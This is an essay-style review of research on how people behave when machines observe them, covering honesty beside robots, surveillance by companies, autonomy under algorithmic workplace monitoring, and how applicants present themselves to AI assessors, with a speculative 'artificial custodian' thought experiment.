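Protte and Mir Djawadi added a risk of detection. In their experiment, participants saw a random draw in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. A human or a machine might then check the report, and a false report could lead to a substantial fine. Some participants knew exactly how the checking worked, while others had only vague information.

With clear rules, people did not cheat significantly more or less with the machine than with the human. With vague rules, they cheated more with the machine. Fewer people exaggerated a little, and more were either completely honest or claimed the maximum.

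If the first result holds up, people's opinion of the checker may matter less once they know the chance of being caught and the penalty. But the lack of a significant difference does not establish that human and machine checks deter people equally. The second result suggests that leaving people guessing about what a machine does with their information can be a mistake. Some people in this experiment may have assumed the worst and behaved accordingly, but others seem to have decided to take as much as they could. An employer who hopes staff will behave better if they don't know what a monitoring system does might see both responses.

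None of this applies directly to lies told to an artificial custodian, because it would have seen how the coin landed. The relevant question is how people treat each other when a machine sees everything they do but doesn't report it. Experiments in which robots share a room with people come somewhat closer to testing this.

### Honesty beside a robot

Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, built an expressive robotic head with animated eyes and asked 60 people to judge which half of a square contained more dots. In most rounds, participants earned 10 cents for choosing one side and 1 cent for choosing the other, whether or not they were right, but the instructions told them to be as accurate as possible. Some did the task alone, some opposite the robot and some opposite an experimenter. The robot and the experimenter looked around and glanced at the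 participant in the same pattern, and neither could see the participant's screen.

The researchers measured cheating by subtracting the rate of mistakes that cost people money from the rate of mistakes that earned them money. The result was 0.29 for people who were alone and 0.20 for those with either the robot or the experimenter. This is weak evidence that a robot makes people as honest as a person does. The difference between being alone and having company only just reached significance in a one-sided test, and only when the team combined the robot and experimenter groups. A separate analysis of accuracy found no effect of company.

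People with the robot also reported less guilt afterwards than people with the experimenter (1.5 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7). Yet they estimated that the robot had looked at them 46% of the time, while people with the experimenter estimated 27%. So the robot may have seemed more watchful than the experimenter while making people feel less bad about cheating.

Some of the same researchers then tested a robot outside the laboratory. In *Let's Be Honest* (2016), Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues put a tray of sweet snacks in a student common area with a sign that read "Reserved". In some sessions the tray was unattended, in others a person sat beside it reading, and in others a tall robot with a moving head stood there. The researchers counted how many people looked at the table and how many of those took something.

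| Session | No observer | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 28 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 61 |
| Second | 3 of 20 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 56 |
| Third | 3 of 58 | 1 of 38 | 13 of 102 |
| Total | 9 of 106 (8%) | 2 of 95 (2%) | 15 of 219 (7%) |

Forlizzi and colleagues conclude that the robot did not prevent people from taking snacks. The totals support that, but almost all the thefts happened in one session. In the first two sessions, only 2 of the 117 people who looked at the robot's table took anything, about the same rate as with the person. People sometimes helped themselves after seeing someone else do it, so a few early takers may have prompted others to follow. The robot also attracted a crowd, with 72% of passers-by looking at its table compared with 45% for the person's. Because there were so few thefts, the researchers reported the numbers without statistical tests.

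What people said is more informative. One worried that the robot was watching them, and another asked it for permission to take a cookie. One student decided that it wasn't listening and that taking one was fine, and another got a friend to turn the robot around first. They were trying to find out whether it could understand or do anything. Nobody needed to test the person this way. The person could have objected, recognised the thief later or told whoever had ordered the snacks, so the comparison involved the observer's power to act and to tell others, as well as being present.

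A robot that visibly understands what is happening may have more effect. *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 123 people in which a robot intervened when participants cheated. According to Protte and Mir Djawadi's summary of this research, people cheat less beside a robot that signals awareness of what is happening than they do alone. But a robot that speaks up when someone cheats shows that it has noticed and also seems to disapprove, so the reduction could come from the robot's apparent understanding, its apparent judgment or fear of what it will do next.

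Hoffman and colleagues expected the effect to change as people became familiar with robots. People may cheat less in front of robots if they learn that robots record and report what they do. But if companies put robots in public places only to make people feel watched, people will probably find out and ignore them.

A simple experiment could test that prediction. Every participant would sit with the same robot, which can plainly see the screen. The experimenters would tell a randomly chosen half that the robot deletes everything at the end of the session, and the other half that a named person will read its report. If participants believed what they were told, any difference in cheating could be attributed to the report. None of the robot experiments described here made that comparison.

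### The company behind the machine

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to convince people that a machine keeps secrets, because they know that somebody owns it. In doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam, D. Zhang used interviews, surveys and an experiment to study what makes people feel watched by digital technology.

Zhang's thesis, *Feeling watched* (2026), reports that the most common belief was that companies do everything they can to collect data for money. A less common one was that governments watch people to manipulate them. In a representative survey of the Dutch population, most people named commercial actors as the ones collecting data, and named AI, devices and governments less often. People felt watched by algorithms, phones and browsers, but they did not think these had enough autonomy or consciousness to start watching anyone on their own.

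So people may see no mind in the machine and still feel watched by someone. If the machine is a commercial product, they can attribute the mind to the company, so the earlier question of how much mind people see in an observer is incomplete.

Zhang, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *Google knows me too well!*, asked 685 Google users in the United Kingdom to open the page where Google lists the interests and personal characteristics it has inferred for advertising. The more accurate people thought their profile was, the more they felt that Google was watching them. On average, they rated their profiles 5.1 out of 10 for accuracy, and Google had correctly inferred only 42% of the characteristics that the researchers could check, such as education and home ownership.

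People who already felt watched may have been readier to recognise themselves in the profile, so its accuracy may not have caused the feeling. Participants were also asked whether "Google" was watching or looking over their shoulders, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would otherwise have blamed the company or its software. People who had turned off personalised advertising had no profile to look at, so the sample left them out, and some of them had presumably turned it off because they disliked being watched.

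People who felt more watched were more inclined to change their settings, but they were also more likely to think that protecting their data was pointless. People who keep using a product may therefore still mind what it records. How watched people feel also doesn't closely match what a device can do. In the thesis, people found social media the most intrusive technology and did not find smart home devices intrusive overall, even though these are inside the home. Advertisements on social media remind people that a company knows something about them, which a thermostat rarely does.

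In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) argues that people confide in chatbots because chatbots seem private and free of judgment, but may become guarded if they learn that a company records and reuses what they say. In one of his studies, some people who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media posted less, expressed fewer emotions and used more "appropriate" language. His prediction about chatbots is plausible, but he did not measure it, since that study was about social media and human researchers.

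### How a machine's records reach people

Saha's first concern is that if a company trains a model on private conversations, the model could in theory reproduce fragments of them in somebody else's chat. This could happen without any employee reading the original conversations.

What users say to a machine can also be heard by people working for the company that makes it. In 2019, journalists revealed that workers for Amazon, Google and Apple listened to samples of what people had said to their voice assistants, to check how well the software understood them. Apple apologised that August. It promised to stop keeping the audio by default and to let its employees listen only to recordings from people who had opted in, which gave users more control.

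Courts can also override a company's promises. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said this continuing obligation ended in September 2025. The court later ordered it to give the other side's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The people who had typed those conversations were not parties to the case. Removing names helps protect them, but someone who describes an unusual illness, a small town and a family quarrel may still be recognisable.

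A provider may also tell the police what a user has written, and it can be criticized either for doing so or for failing to. OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it sends conversations to human reviewers when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, and that it may contact the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said at the time that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the company acknowledged that it had banned the suspect's account the previous year without alerting the police, and said it would change how it decides on referrals.

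Some of these disclosures expose a person much more than others. A reviewer who hears one anonymous recording learns less than a police officer who receives a name and a transcript. Most conversations probably never reach either. But users can't tell in advance which ones will, so it isn't safe to assume with any of these products that nobody will ever know.

Technical design can reduce the risk. Saha recommends software that runs on a person's own device and does not send their words to a company. He also mentions federated learning, in which devices help to train a shared model without sending in their raw data, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Such methods can keep a person's words from being exposed through training or read by a company's staff. They don't stop someone with access to the device from reading what is stored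 on it, and a court may be able to demand the device.

With today's products, the fact that a machine doesn't judge people is a poor guide to how much they risk by confiding in it. The observers also include the company's staff and anyone who can compel them to hand over its records. If users feel less restrained with a chatbot than with a friend, part of the reason may be that they underestimate how many people could see what they write.

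### A custodian that really tells no one

An artificial custodian would by definition close all of these routes, so people who believed it would keep their secrets would no longer have to fear that an employer or neighbour might learn about a private habit. It would also remove some of the pressure that makes people treat each other well.

How much the custodian reduced the pressure to behave well would depend on whom it replaced. Adding a custodian that never talks doesn't make a man who was alone any freer to misbehave. But if it replaces a carer, a shop assistant or a night porter, it removes someone who could have told others that he was cruel to his brother or had left without paying for something. He can then be confident that only the custodian knows. The coin-toss experiment suggests that some people would take advantage of this, though mostly in small ways, and that others would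 behave as before. Victims and passers-by could still talk, so the loss of restraint would be greatest for acts that nobody else was likely to notice.

Silence would also deprive people of credit for what they did well. Suppose someone accuses the man of a burglary that took place while he was at home singing. The custodian knows he is innocent but may not say so. Letting people release their own records would help him, but it could undermine everyone's secrecy. If a hundred people are under suspicion and the 99 who are innocent all ask the custodian to clear them, others can infer that the remaining person is guilty. Innocent people with something else to hide, such as an affair on the night of the burglary, would then have to choose between exposing it and looking guilty. To protect them, the custodian would have to refuse even people who asked it to release their own records.

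People may also find it hard to believe that a machine keeps their secrets. They can discover that a secret has leaked but can rarely confirm that it hasn't, since most leaks would be invisible to them. Even years without any sign of a leak would be only weak evidence that the secret had been kept. People used to products that belong to companies may still assume that somebody is behind this one too. If they were unsure, they might react as people did to the vague rules in Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment, with some behaving as though everyone would find out and others as though nobody would. That experiment involved fines and a single decision, so this is only a guess about how people would live with a permanent observer.

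The hardest case is a planned murder. OpenAI's reviewers can call the police because they can't intervene themselves. A custodian that isn't allowed to tell anyone must either let the murder happen or prevent it by controlling what the person can do, for example by locking a door or hiding a knife.

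## Autonomy and resistance under algorithmic monitoring

An observer can make people feel controlled without physically restricting them. A man who knows that software is counting his phone calls may hurry through them even if nobody has told him to. He feels less autonomous, and people who feel this way often resist by complaining, avoiding monitored places, pretending to be busy, putting in less effort or leaving.

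Most of the research is about workplaces, where software now tracks much of what supervisors used to watch. Two teams have tested whether people feel more or less free when an algorithm monitors them instead of a person, and their results conflict. One found that people prefer the algorithm and expect to feel more autonomous under it, while the other found that people monitored by an algorithm feel less autonomous, complain more and get less done.

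### Informational and controlling observation

Both teams start from cognitive evaluation theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. According to the theory, people can experience the same observation as informational, if it tells them how they are doing and leaves them to decide what to do about it, or as controlling, if it presses them to produce a particular result. Controlling observation reduces perceived autonomy, and with it intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. If the man who sings in his kitchen asks a program which notes were flat, the answer is informational. If his landlord gives him a rent discount for singing in tune, the same answer becomes controlling, and he may stop enjoying singing.

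Mark Lepper and David Greene (1975) gave nursery-school children a new activity and told some of them that an adult would monitor them through a television camera. Weeks later, when the activity was available in the classroom, those children showed less interest in it than children who had played without a camera.

The effect of being watched also depends on the watcher's reasons. In *Surveillant intentions and intrinsic motivation* (1993), Enzle and Anderson found that people watched for informational reasons kept more of their intrinsic motivation than people whose watcher wanted to control them.

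The watchers in both experiments were people, or a camera with a person behind it. With software, the motives of the company behind it may be the ones that matter, since most people in the Dutch survey thought companies were collecting their data.

### A preference for algorithms over analysts

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, predicted that people would accept tracking more readily from an algorithm than from a person. They reasoned that people tracked by software expect less judgment, which reduces the pressure to behave in approved ways and makes them feel more autonomous. They tested this in five experiments with a total of 3,499 people. Raveendhran later co-wrote the experiments on comfort from AI, which found a difference in fear of judgment similar to the one predicted here.

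In one study, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would supposedly track them during an aptitude test. It would record how long they spent on each question, how often they left the test to browse the internet and how they ranked against other users. Students read that both versions raised performance by 65% and sent feedback by text message. The only difference was whether an algorithm or an analyst examined the data, and 79.4% of the students chose the algorithm.

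The students then took a test in a laboratory, believing that either an algorithm alone or an algorithm with human oversight was tracking them. Afterwards, 91 of them described the experience in writing. Worries about judgment appeared in 17% of answers from the algorithm-only group and 36% of answers from the human-oversight group. This is one of the few results in the paper from people who thought the tracking was real, but the sample is small and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

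To test the reasoning about judgment and autonomy, Raveendhran and Fast asked 215 MBA students to compare two job offers. Both companies made employees wear a badge that measured how long they sat at their desks and how much they talked in meetings. At one company an algorithm analysed the data and no person saw it, while at the other a human resources analyst read the data and wrote the reports. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the analyst. They also expected to worry less about being judged with the algorithm (3.95 versus 4.70) and to feel more autonomous (2.71 versus 2.29).

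The difference in job ratings was 0.88 points. The analysis attributed 0.32 points to less worry about being judged on its own, 0.15 to greater autonomy on its own, and 0.11 to the full sequence, in which less worry leads to more autonomy. It attributed the other 0.30 points to neither factor. Judgment and autonomy together therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the preference, but the sequence at the centre of the theory accounted for only an eighth of the preference. Because people gave all the ratings in the same session, the analysis can't establish that worry, autonomy or job preference caused one another.

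### Tracking compared with no tracking

The MBA students did not like either job, rating both below 4, the midpoint of the scale. They also rated autonomy below 4 in both. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the experiment with other participants and added a company that did no tracking, people preferred that company. People who prefer tracking by an algorithm therefore mind it less than tracking by a person, but they don't necessarily welcome it.

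A later experiment in the same series shows how large that difference is. More than 1,000 people imagined running a training team at a consulting firm. Some read that the firm did no tracking. Others read that employees wore badges whose data went to an algorithm, an analyst at the badge maker, or an analyst at their own firm.

| Who or what analysed the data | Expected intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) | Liked the situation |
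|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 5.24 | 82% |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 47% |
| Analyst at the badge company | 4.73 | 40% |
| Analyst at their own firm | 4.64 | 41% |

Replacing an analyst with an algorithm raised the share of people who liked the situation by 6 or 7 percentage points. Removing the tracking raised it by another 35 points. The differences in motivation between people tracked by the algorithm and people tracked by analysts are weaker evidence than Raveendhran and Fast suggest. Their statistical tests included people who weren't tracked, who were the most motivated and may have produced much of the result. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the gap between the algorithm and the outside analyst could easily be due to chance.

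People expected to feel judged even if only an algorithm saw their data. In the last experiment, 1,003 people imagined working in an airline's call centre that offered them an optional smartwatch. They rated how judged and evaluated the tracking would make them feel at 5.8 out of 7 if an analyst saw the data and at 5.3 if only an algorithm did. The difference is reliable, but 5.3 is still well above the midpoint. People expected to feel less judged if the watch tracked their health than if it tracked their calls, but they were no more willing to wear the health watch.

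People in that experiment also thought the algorithm's feedback would be more trustworthy and less biased than the analyst's, though of about the same quality, and this explained part of the difference in acceptance. An employee who thinks his manager has favourites might therefore prefer an algorithm even if he doesn't mind being judged.

### Worse reactions to "AI" than to a research assistant

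*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four studies. In the first, 107 people recalled one time when artificial intelligence had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomous with the AI (2.8 compared with 3.3 out of 7) and wanting to resist it more. But the two occasions may have differed in other ways. For example, someone might have compared strict software at work with a kind teacher at school.

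The next study used real tasks. Groups of students met on Zoom and had to think of as many themes for a theme park as they could. The researchers told some groups that an AI was monitoring and evaluating them, and added a Zoom account they had named "AI Technology Feed" to the meeting. Other groups met a research assistant who said she would check on them. After three minutes, every group received a message that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes, inventing attractions for a section of the park.

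When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 30.9% of the students under the supposed AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of those under the assistant. The AI groups also produced fewer ideas on their own, 6.07 per person against 8.37 (d = 0.52). But the AI stayed in the meeting and sent its message in writing, while the assistant did not stay and gave hers aloud.

Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a further study with 117 participants. Both observers now stayed on Zoom throughout with a blank feed and sent written messages. Only 11.7% of participants criticised the AI this time, but none criticised the human observer. Those observed by the AI again produced fewer ideas (6.18 versus 7.74) and felt less autonomous (3.9 versus 4.6, d = 0.70).

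The students had good reason to complain, because the message arrived after three minutes no matter how many ideas a group had produced. One student said it wasn't accurate because he had been trying to write a lot down, and another said the AI "went off" while people were still thinking. The assistant's groups received equally undeserved criticism, but few of them objected. Perhaps people forgive a person for being unfair more readily than they forgive an AI, or are just more reluctant to complain about someone they have met, especially to the researchers she works for.

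Schlund and Zitek's data don't support treating the drop in ideas as resistance, though the researchers counted it as a possible form because the monitoring was supposed to make people produce more. People who felt less autonomous produced about as many ideas as people who felt more autonomous, and adjusting for autonomy left the gap between AI and human monitoring at about 1.5 ideas. The researchers suggest that people may have found the AI cold and unsettling, or had trouble concentrating. Trouble concentrating fits the evidence that machine observers affect performance mainly by taking up attention.

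It is also possible that the AI did no harm and the assistant helped. People seem to care more about the impression they make on a person than on a machine, as the coin-toss experiment found, so students may have tried harder for her. Everyone in these studies was monitored, so we can't tell whether people under the AI did worse than they would have done without monitoring.

### Does the purpose of monitoring explain the conflict?

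Schlund and Zitek suggest that the findings disagree because most of the tracking in Raveendhran and Fast's experiments was supposed to help people improve, whereas their own participants faced evaluation. People can ignore mistakes made by software that only gives advice, and no human sees the results. But when software evaluates them, a mistake can harm them and they may have no way to correct it.

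To test this, they asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person analysed the calls, either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development. Raveendhran and Fast had already varied the purpose in a similar way, telling 1,101 employed adults that a company would use data from badges either for feedback alone or for business and personnel decisions. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

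| Study and rating | Feedback: algorithm | Feedback: person | Evaluation or decisions: algorithm | Evaluation or decisions: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Schlund and Zitek, intention to quit | 4.34 | 4.55 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance | 3.28 | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.59 |

Schlund and Zitek's results fit their explanation. People felt less autonomous with the algorithm than with a person when they were being evaluated, but there was no reliable difference when the purpose was feedback. Raveendhran and Fast's results fit it less well, because their participants still preferred the algorithm when the company used the data to make decisions about them.

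The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, the algorithm did worse relative to the person when people had more at stake. Raveendhran and Fast found that the preference for the algorithm fell from 0.47 points to 0.32. That drop was not significant, but their experiment was too small to rule out a change as large as the one in Schlund and Zitek's ratings of quitting. The remaining disagreement about evaluation comes from two weak, opposite effects. People in Raveendhran and Fast's experiment preferred the algorithm (d of about 0.18), which by a rough calculation only just reaches significance. People in Schlund and Zitek's were more inclined to quit because of it (d of 0.18), which just misses significance.

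The two teams also asked different questions. Raveendhran and Fast did not measure autonomy in this experiment, and someone can accept an algorithm because it is less embarrassing or biased, even if he thinks it leaves him less freedom. They also told participants that the company would make the decisions, but not who or what within it would do so. A participant could easily have imagined a manager reading the algorithm's report. In Schlund and Zitek's version, the algorithm itself did the evaluating. People may be happy for software to measure their work but still object to it interpreting the measurements.

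Purpose therefore explains some of the conflict but not all of it. In Schlund and Zitek's study, purpose also mattered more than whether the observer was an algorithm or a person. Changing the purpose moved autonomy ratings under the algorithm by about 0.7 points, while the largest difference between the algorithm and the person was about 0.4.

### What "human monitoring" meant

The human observers differed between the two papers. Raveendhran and Fast kept the sensors and software the same in both conditions and changed only who analyzed the data and gave feedback. In the human condition, participants pictured a badge with microphones that measured their tone of voice, and an analyst who read the results. The analyst was thus an additional observer with access to everything the machine had recorded. Schlund and Zitek's students were observed by either a supposed AI or a research assistant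 on a video call. The assistant could see their document and hear them talk, but no software took measurements.

People could prefer an assistant to an algorithm, and an algorithm to an analyst with a stream of microphone data, without contradicting themselves. A supervisor who walks past a desk sees little and forgets most of it, so an employee keeps some privacy. An analyst with badge data can judge the employee as a supervisor would, but also has a lasting record. If this explains the conflicting findings, people most dislike being monitored by software and a person together. But no experiment has compared all three arrangements, and the explanation doesn't account for Schlund and Zitek's feedback conditions, where people felt about equally autonomous with a human and an algorithm.

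The combination is also normal at work. *Algorithmic Management* cites the sociologist Alex Wood's argument that most algorithmic management systems mix people and software, and that highly automated ones, such as ride-hailing platforms, are rare. In a representative survey in Germany and Spain, the most common use of these systems was scheduling shifts. Employees can therefore seldom be sure that only an algorithm sees their data, although the MBA students were asked to believe this about one of their job offers.

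Another difference is that most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants said how they expected to feel, while Schlund and Zitek's students were monitored. People may imagine an algorithm as a discreet adviser and change their minds when they receive its criticism. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants who only imagined being telephone workers also felt less autonomous under an algorithm that evaluated them, and the students who took the aptitude test worried less about judgment when no human was involved.

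Negative feedback probably made the reaction to the AI worse. Undeserved criticism shows that the observer has misunderstood, and people may be quicker to blame the misunderstanding on the limits of software than on the limits of a person. But the telephone workers received no criticism, so criticism isn't necessary for the effect.

Finally, the two papers measured autonomy with related questions that covered slightly different things. Raveendhran and Fast asked, for example, whether the badge would make people feel that someone or something else dictated their behaviour. Schlund and Zitek adapted the questions and included one about feeling "too closely observed, monitored, and evaluated". Someone could agree with that because the AI monitors them constantly, yet still feel free to do as they like.

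### Reasons that a machine can't see

Schlund and Zitek think people feel constrained by algorithms because they expect to be misunderstood. This expectation comes from a belief called decontextualisation, that a machine registers what someone did but not the reasons or circumstances. Suppose a call-centre worker is expected to finish calls in six minutes but spends twenty with a customer whose husband has just died. A supervisor who listened in would probably understand, but a program that counts minutes would record one very slow call. If she expects only the program to check, she has to choose between cutting the customer off and accepting a bad score.

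Monitoring by a program that doesn't account for reasons reduces a worker's freedom, even when it involves no disapproval of her. Under a sympathetic supervisor, she can do anything she could justify if asked, but the program limits her to the much smaller set of actions that look right without an explanation.

People may exaggerate the contrast. Schlund and Zitek cite research on the "illusion of transparency", the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what we are thinking and feeling. The supervisor may not notice that the customer is grieving, or may not care. People also overestimate how well they understand how others reach decisions. The worker's preference for a human could therefore come partly from too much faith in the human. Schlund and Zitek also cite Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), who found that people thought algorithmic decisions about staff were unfair because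 they felt reduced to numbers. Fast also found, in other research, that people prefer algorithms for tracking.

van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, studied the belief among people who work under algorithms. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs through online platforms, on three occasions. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, thought their treatment less fair and worried more about privacy. These attitudes were in turn related to whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, change how it worked or resist it.

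Among workers who thought the algorithm ignored their circumstances (decontextualisation), surveillance had a stronger negative relationship with trust and fairness but a weaker relationship with privacy concerns. This may be because an observer that misses the reasons for people's actions judges them poorly but also learns less about their lives. To treat the call-centre worker fairly, the program would need information about the customer's bereavement and perhaps the worker's own. The study doesn't establish this explanation, and it didn't compare algorithms with human supervisors. It also can't show that surveillance caused the attitudes, because workers who already distrusted a platform may have noticed more surveillance.

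The same trade-off may explain the conflicting experiments. If people think software can't understand them, they have less reason to feel ashamed and more reason to fear its mistakes. People with something embarrassing to hide should then prefer the software, while people with a good excuse should prefer a human. Software that understood reasons would help people with excuses, but it would also seem more capable of judging everyone. Schlund and Zitek finished their studies before ChatGPT was released, so their participants had little experience of machines that could discuss a person's circumstances.

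### When people want a human to judge them

People sometimes choose a human observer even when that person is certain to judge them. However, in *When and why consumers prefer human-free behavior tracking products*, Raveendhran and Fast (2024) studied devices that people might buy for themselves, and three of their four studies compared sleep or fitness trackers that sent data to either an algorithm or a human analyst. In all three, people preferred the algorithm, by 0.6 to 0.8 points out of 7, and worried less about being judged.

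In one of the fitness studies, the preference was weaker among people who were more satisfied with their fitness, perhaps because they had less to be embarrassed about. Worry about judgment explained the preference overall in the other two studies, but in this one it explained the preference only among women. The researchers had not planned in advance to analyze men and women separately, so that analysis needs repeating.

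The fourth study asked 801 people to imagine dance training with a smart ring and a camera, either to lose weight or to compete on the television programme *Dancing with the Stars*. An algorithm or an expert dance coach would analyse their movements. People training to lose weight preferred the algorithm (4.4 compared with 3.8), but those training to compete preferred the coach (5.1 compared with 4.1).

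Contestants would soon face human judges, so the coach's ability to judge them was useful. Raveendhran and Fast also suggest that people expect a coach to understand the circumstances and to say, for instance, that a session went well considering how it began, which is the opposite of decontextualisation. The experiment can't separate these reasons from the simpler one that a dance coach seems more suitable for a dance competition than for a diet. But when the researchers checked this in a follow-up, people thought the coach's knowledge was equally useful for both.

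The result qualifies the idea that people feel freer without human judgment. People who have chosen a goal may want a demanding observer to help them reach it, and may not feel the pressure as a loss of autonomy. Raveendhran and Fast add that a machine might make it easier to give up, since nobody would be disappointed. They did not test whether people tracked by a human are more likely to reach their goals.

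### Monitoring in real jobs

Most of these participants never had a job that depended on the monitoring. Research on actual workplaces has mainly examined how electronic monitoring of any kind affects employees, compared with less monitoring or none.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples from laboratories and workplaces. Electronic monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11). If the monitored and unmonitored groups are the same size, the stress correlation means the average monitored employee feels more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored employees. Monitoring had practically no correlation with performance (−0.01). It was also associated with slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such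 as wasting the company's resources or being rude to colleagues, which employers often want monitoring to prevent.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) reached much the same conclusion from 94 samples. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress. The two reviews probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

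Opposing effects can cancel out and produce an average of zero. Siegel and colleagues describe two opposing theories. According to agency theory, employees have their own interests and slack off when nobody can tell, so monitoring should make them work harder. The economist Bruno Frey argued that monitoring also tells employees that their employer distrusts them, and that they may respond by working less hard. Both could be true in the same office, where someone who used to slack off may work harder while a conscientious colleague stops staying late.

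Some field studies do find benefits from monitoring. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave (2014) found that call centre employees scored higher on call quality when they were assessed electronically more often. Raveendhran and Fast cite research by Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) in which monitoring technology made honest employees more productive, apparently because they felt it was fairer when colleagues could no longer get away with theft. Siegel and colleagues mention a study in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target to meet.

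However, Siegel and colleagues found signs that monitoring harms satisfaction and causes stress more when it comes with performance targets or with feedback. The feedback result fits poorly with the idea that people don't mind monitoring that helps them develop. Feedback from an employer may seldom be purely informational, since an employee who ignores it can expect criticism at the next review.

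An earlier version of Ravid's review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that employees have more positive attitudes when employers monitor them more transparently and less invasively. Monitoring with no explicit purpose did not improve performance. Raveendhran and Fast cite a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 30% of employees in 2018 were comfortable with their employer tracking personal data, rising to 50% if the employer explained why.

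Explaining why employees are monitored helps only as long as they believe the explanation. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario states that a disproportionate amount of workplace monitoring is meant to control workers and increase productivity, although employers can also use it for training and safety. Schlund and Zitek warn that employees may react badly if a company promises to use monitoring for their development and then uses it to evaluate them. A company could keep that promise for years and then break it when choosing whom to dismiss, so employees may have reason to be cautious even with an honest employer.

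Workers can also resist by hiding good work. In a study that Raveendhran and Fast cite, Ethan Bernstein (2012) found that workers in a Chinese phone factory had developed faster techniques and hid them from their managers, because following the official method was easier than explaining a better one. When he put curtains around some production lines, giving the workers a backstage in Goffman's sense, output rose. An algorithm that compared every movement with the official method would have removed that backstage, even if it did not judge the workers.

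The reviews can't show whether monitoring by an algorithm is better or worse than monitoring by a supervisor, because most of the monitoring they cover sends data to managers. Short experiments don't settle the question either. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies underestimate the effects of monitoring on satisfaction and stress at work, and cite an experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The field studies have concentrated on call centres, where the work was already highly standardised. Jansen et al. (2025), in *Watched but not seen*, describe electronic monitoring as a kind of "workplace imprisonment" and point out that recent advances in AI have made it more available and more intense. Averages from older systems may therefore understate its current effects on employees.

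### A custodian with no employer

An artificial custodian would have no production targets, so its purpose would be closer to that of developmental monitoring, where Schlund and Zitek's participants felt no less autonomous with an algorithm than with a person. But they did not feel very autonomous with either, giving average ratings of 3.2 and 3.0 out of 7, and they could at least imagine leaving the job.

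The custodian's control over the man's food, heating and medicine also makes it harder for its observations to stay informational. Suppose it notices that he sleeps badly when he sings late at night and mentions this to him. He can ignore the advice, but he may wonder whether his provisions will change if he does so too often. The remark could feel like an instruction to him even if the custodian would never withhold anything. The custodian could reduce the pressure by promising that nothing he needs depends on how he behaves, and by speaking only when he asks.

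It would be harder to stop people from adjusting their lives to what they think the custodian can understand. If the custodian knew only that the man was awake at two in the morning, he might go to bed early to avoid its concern. If it also knew he was singing because it was the anniversary of his mother's death, it could leave him alone, but then it would know about his grief.

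## How people change their behaviour to suit a machine assessor

Most people whom software assesses have to guess what it rewards, unlike a call-centre worker who cuts off a grieving customer because she knows a program is counting her minutes. People guess differently about a machine than about a person, so they may change their behaviour in ways they would not for a human assessor, or change it more than they would for one.

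### Sounding analytical for an AI

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 people in total. They found that job applicants who think an AI is assessing them stress their analytical side and play down their intuition and emotions. The researchers call this the "AI assessment effect".

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. Those who expected an AI to assess them described their approach as more analytical than those who expected a person (6.00 compared with 5.59 out of 7, d = 0.44) and as less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82, d = 0.43).

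People can claim to be analytical on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the researchers also designed a task that forced a choice. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The result decided who could join an exclusive pool of research participants, and either "a qualified algorithm" or "a qualified person" would assess it. The score is the sum of the ranks given to the four analytical attributes. It is 10 if they take the top four places, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed, and 26 if they take the bottom four, so a lower score means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The table shows the median scores in four experiments, three of which had an extra condition.

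| Participants | Algorithm | Person | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | Algorithm, after writing why one's expectations of it might be wrong: 20 |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | Algorithm, after writing why it might focus on emotion and intuition: 21 |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | AI assesses first, a person makes the final decision: 19 |

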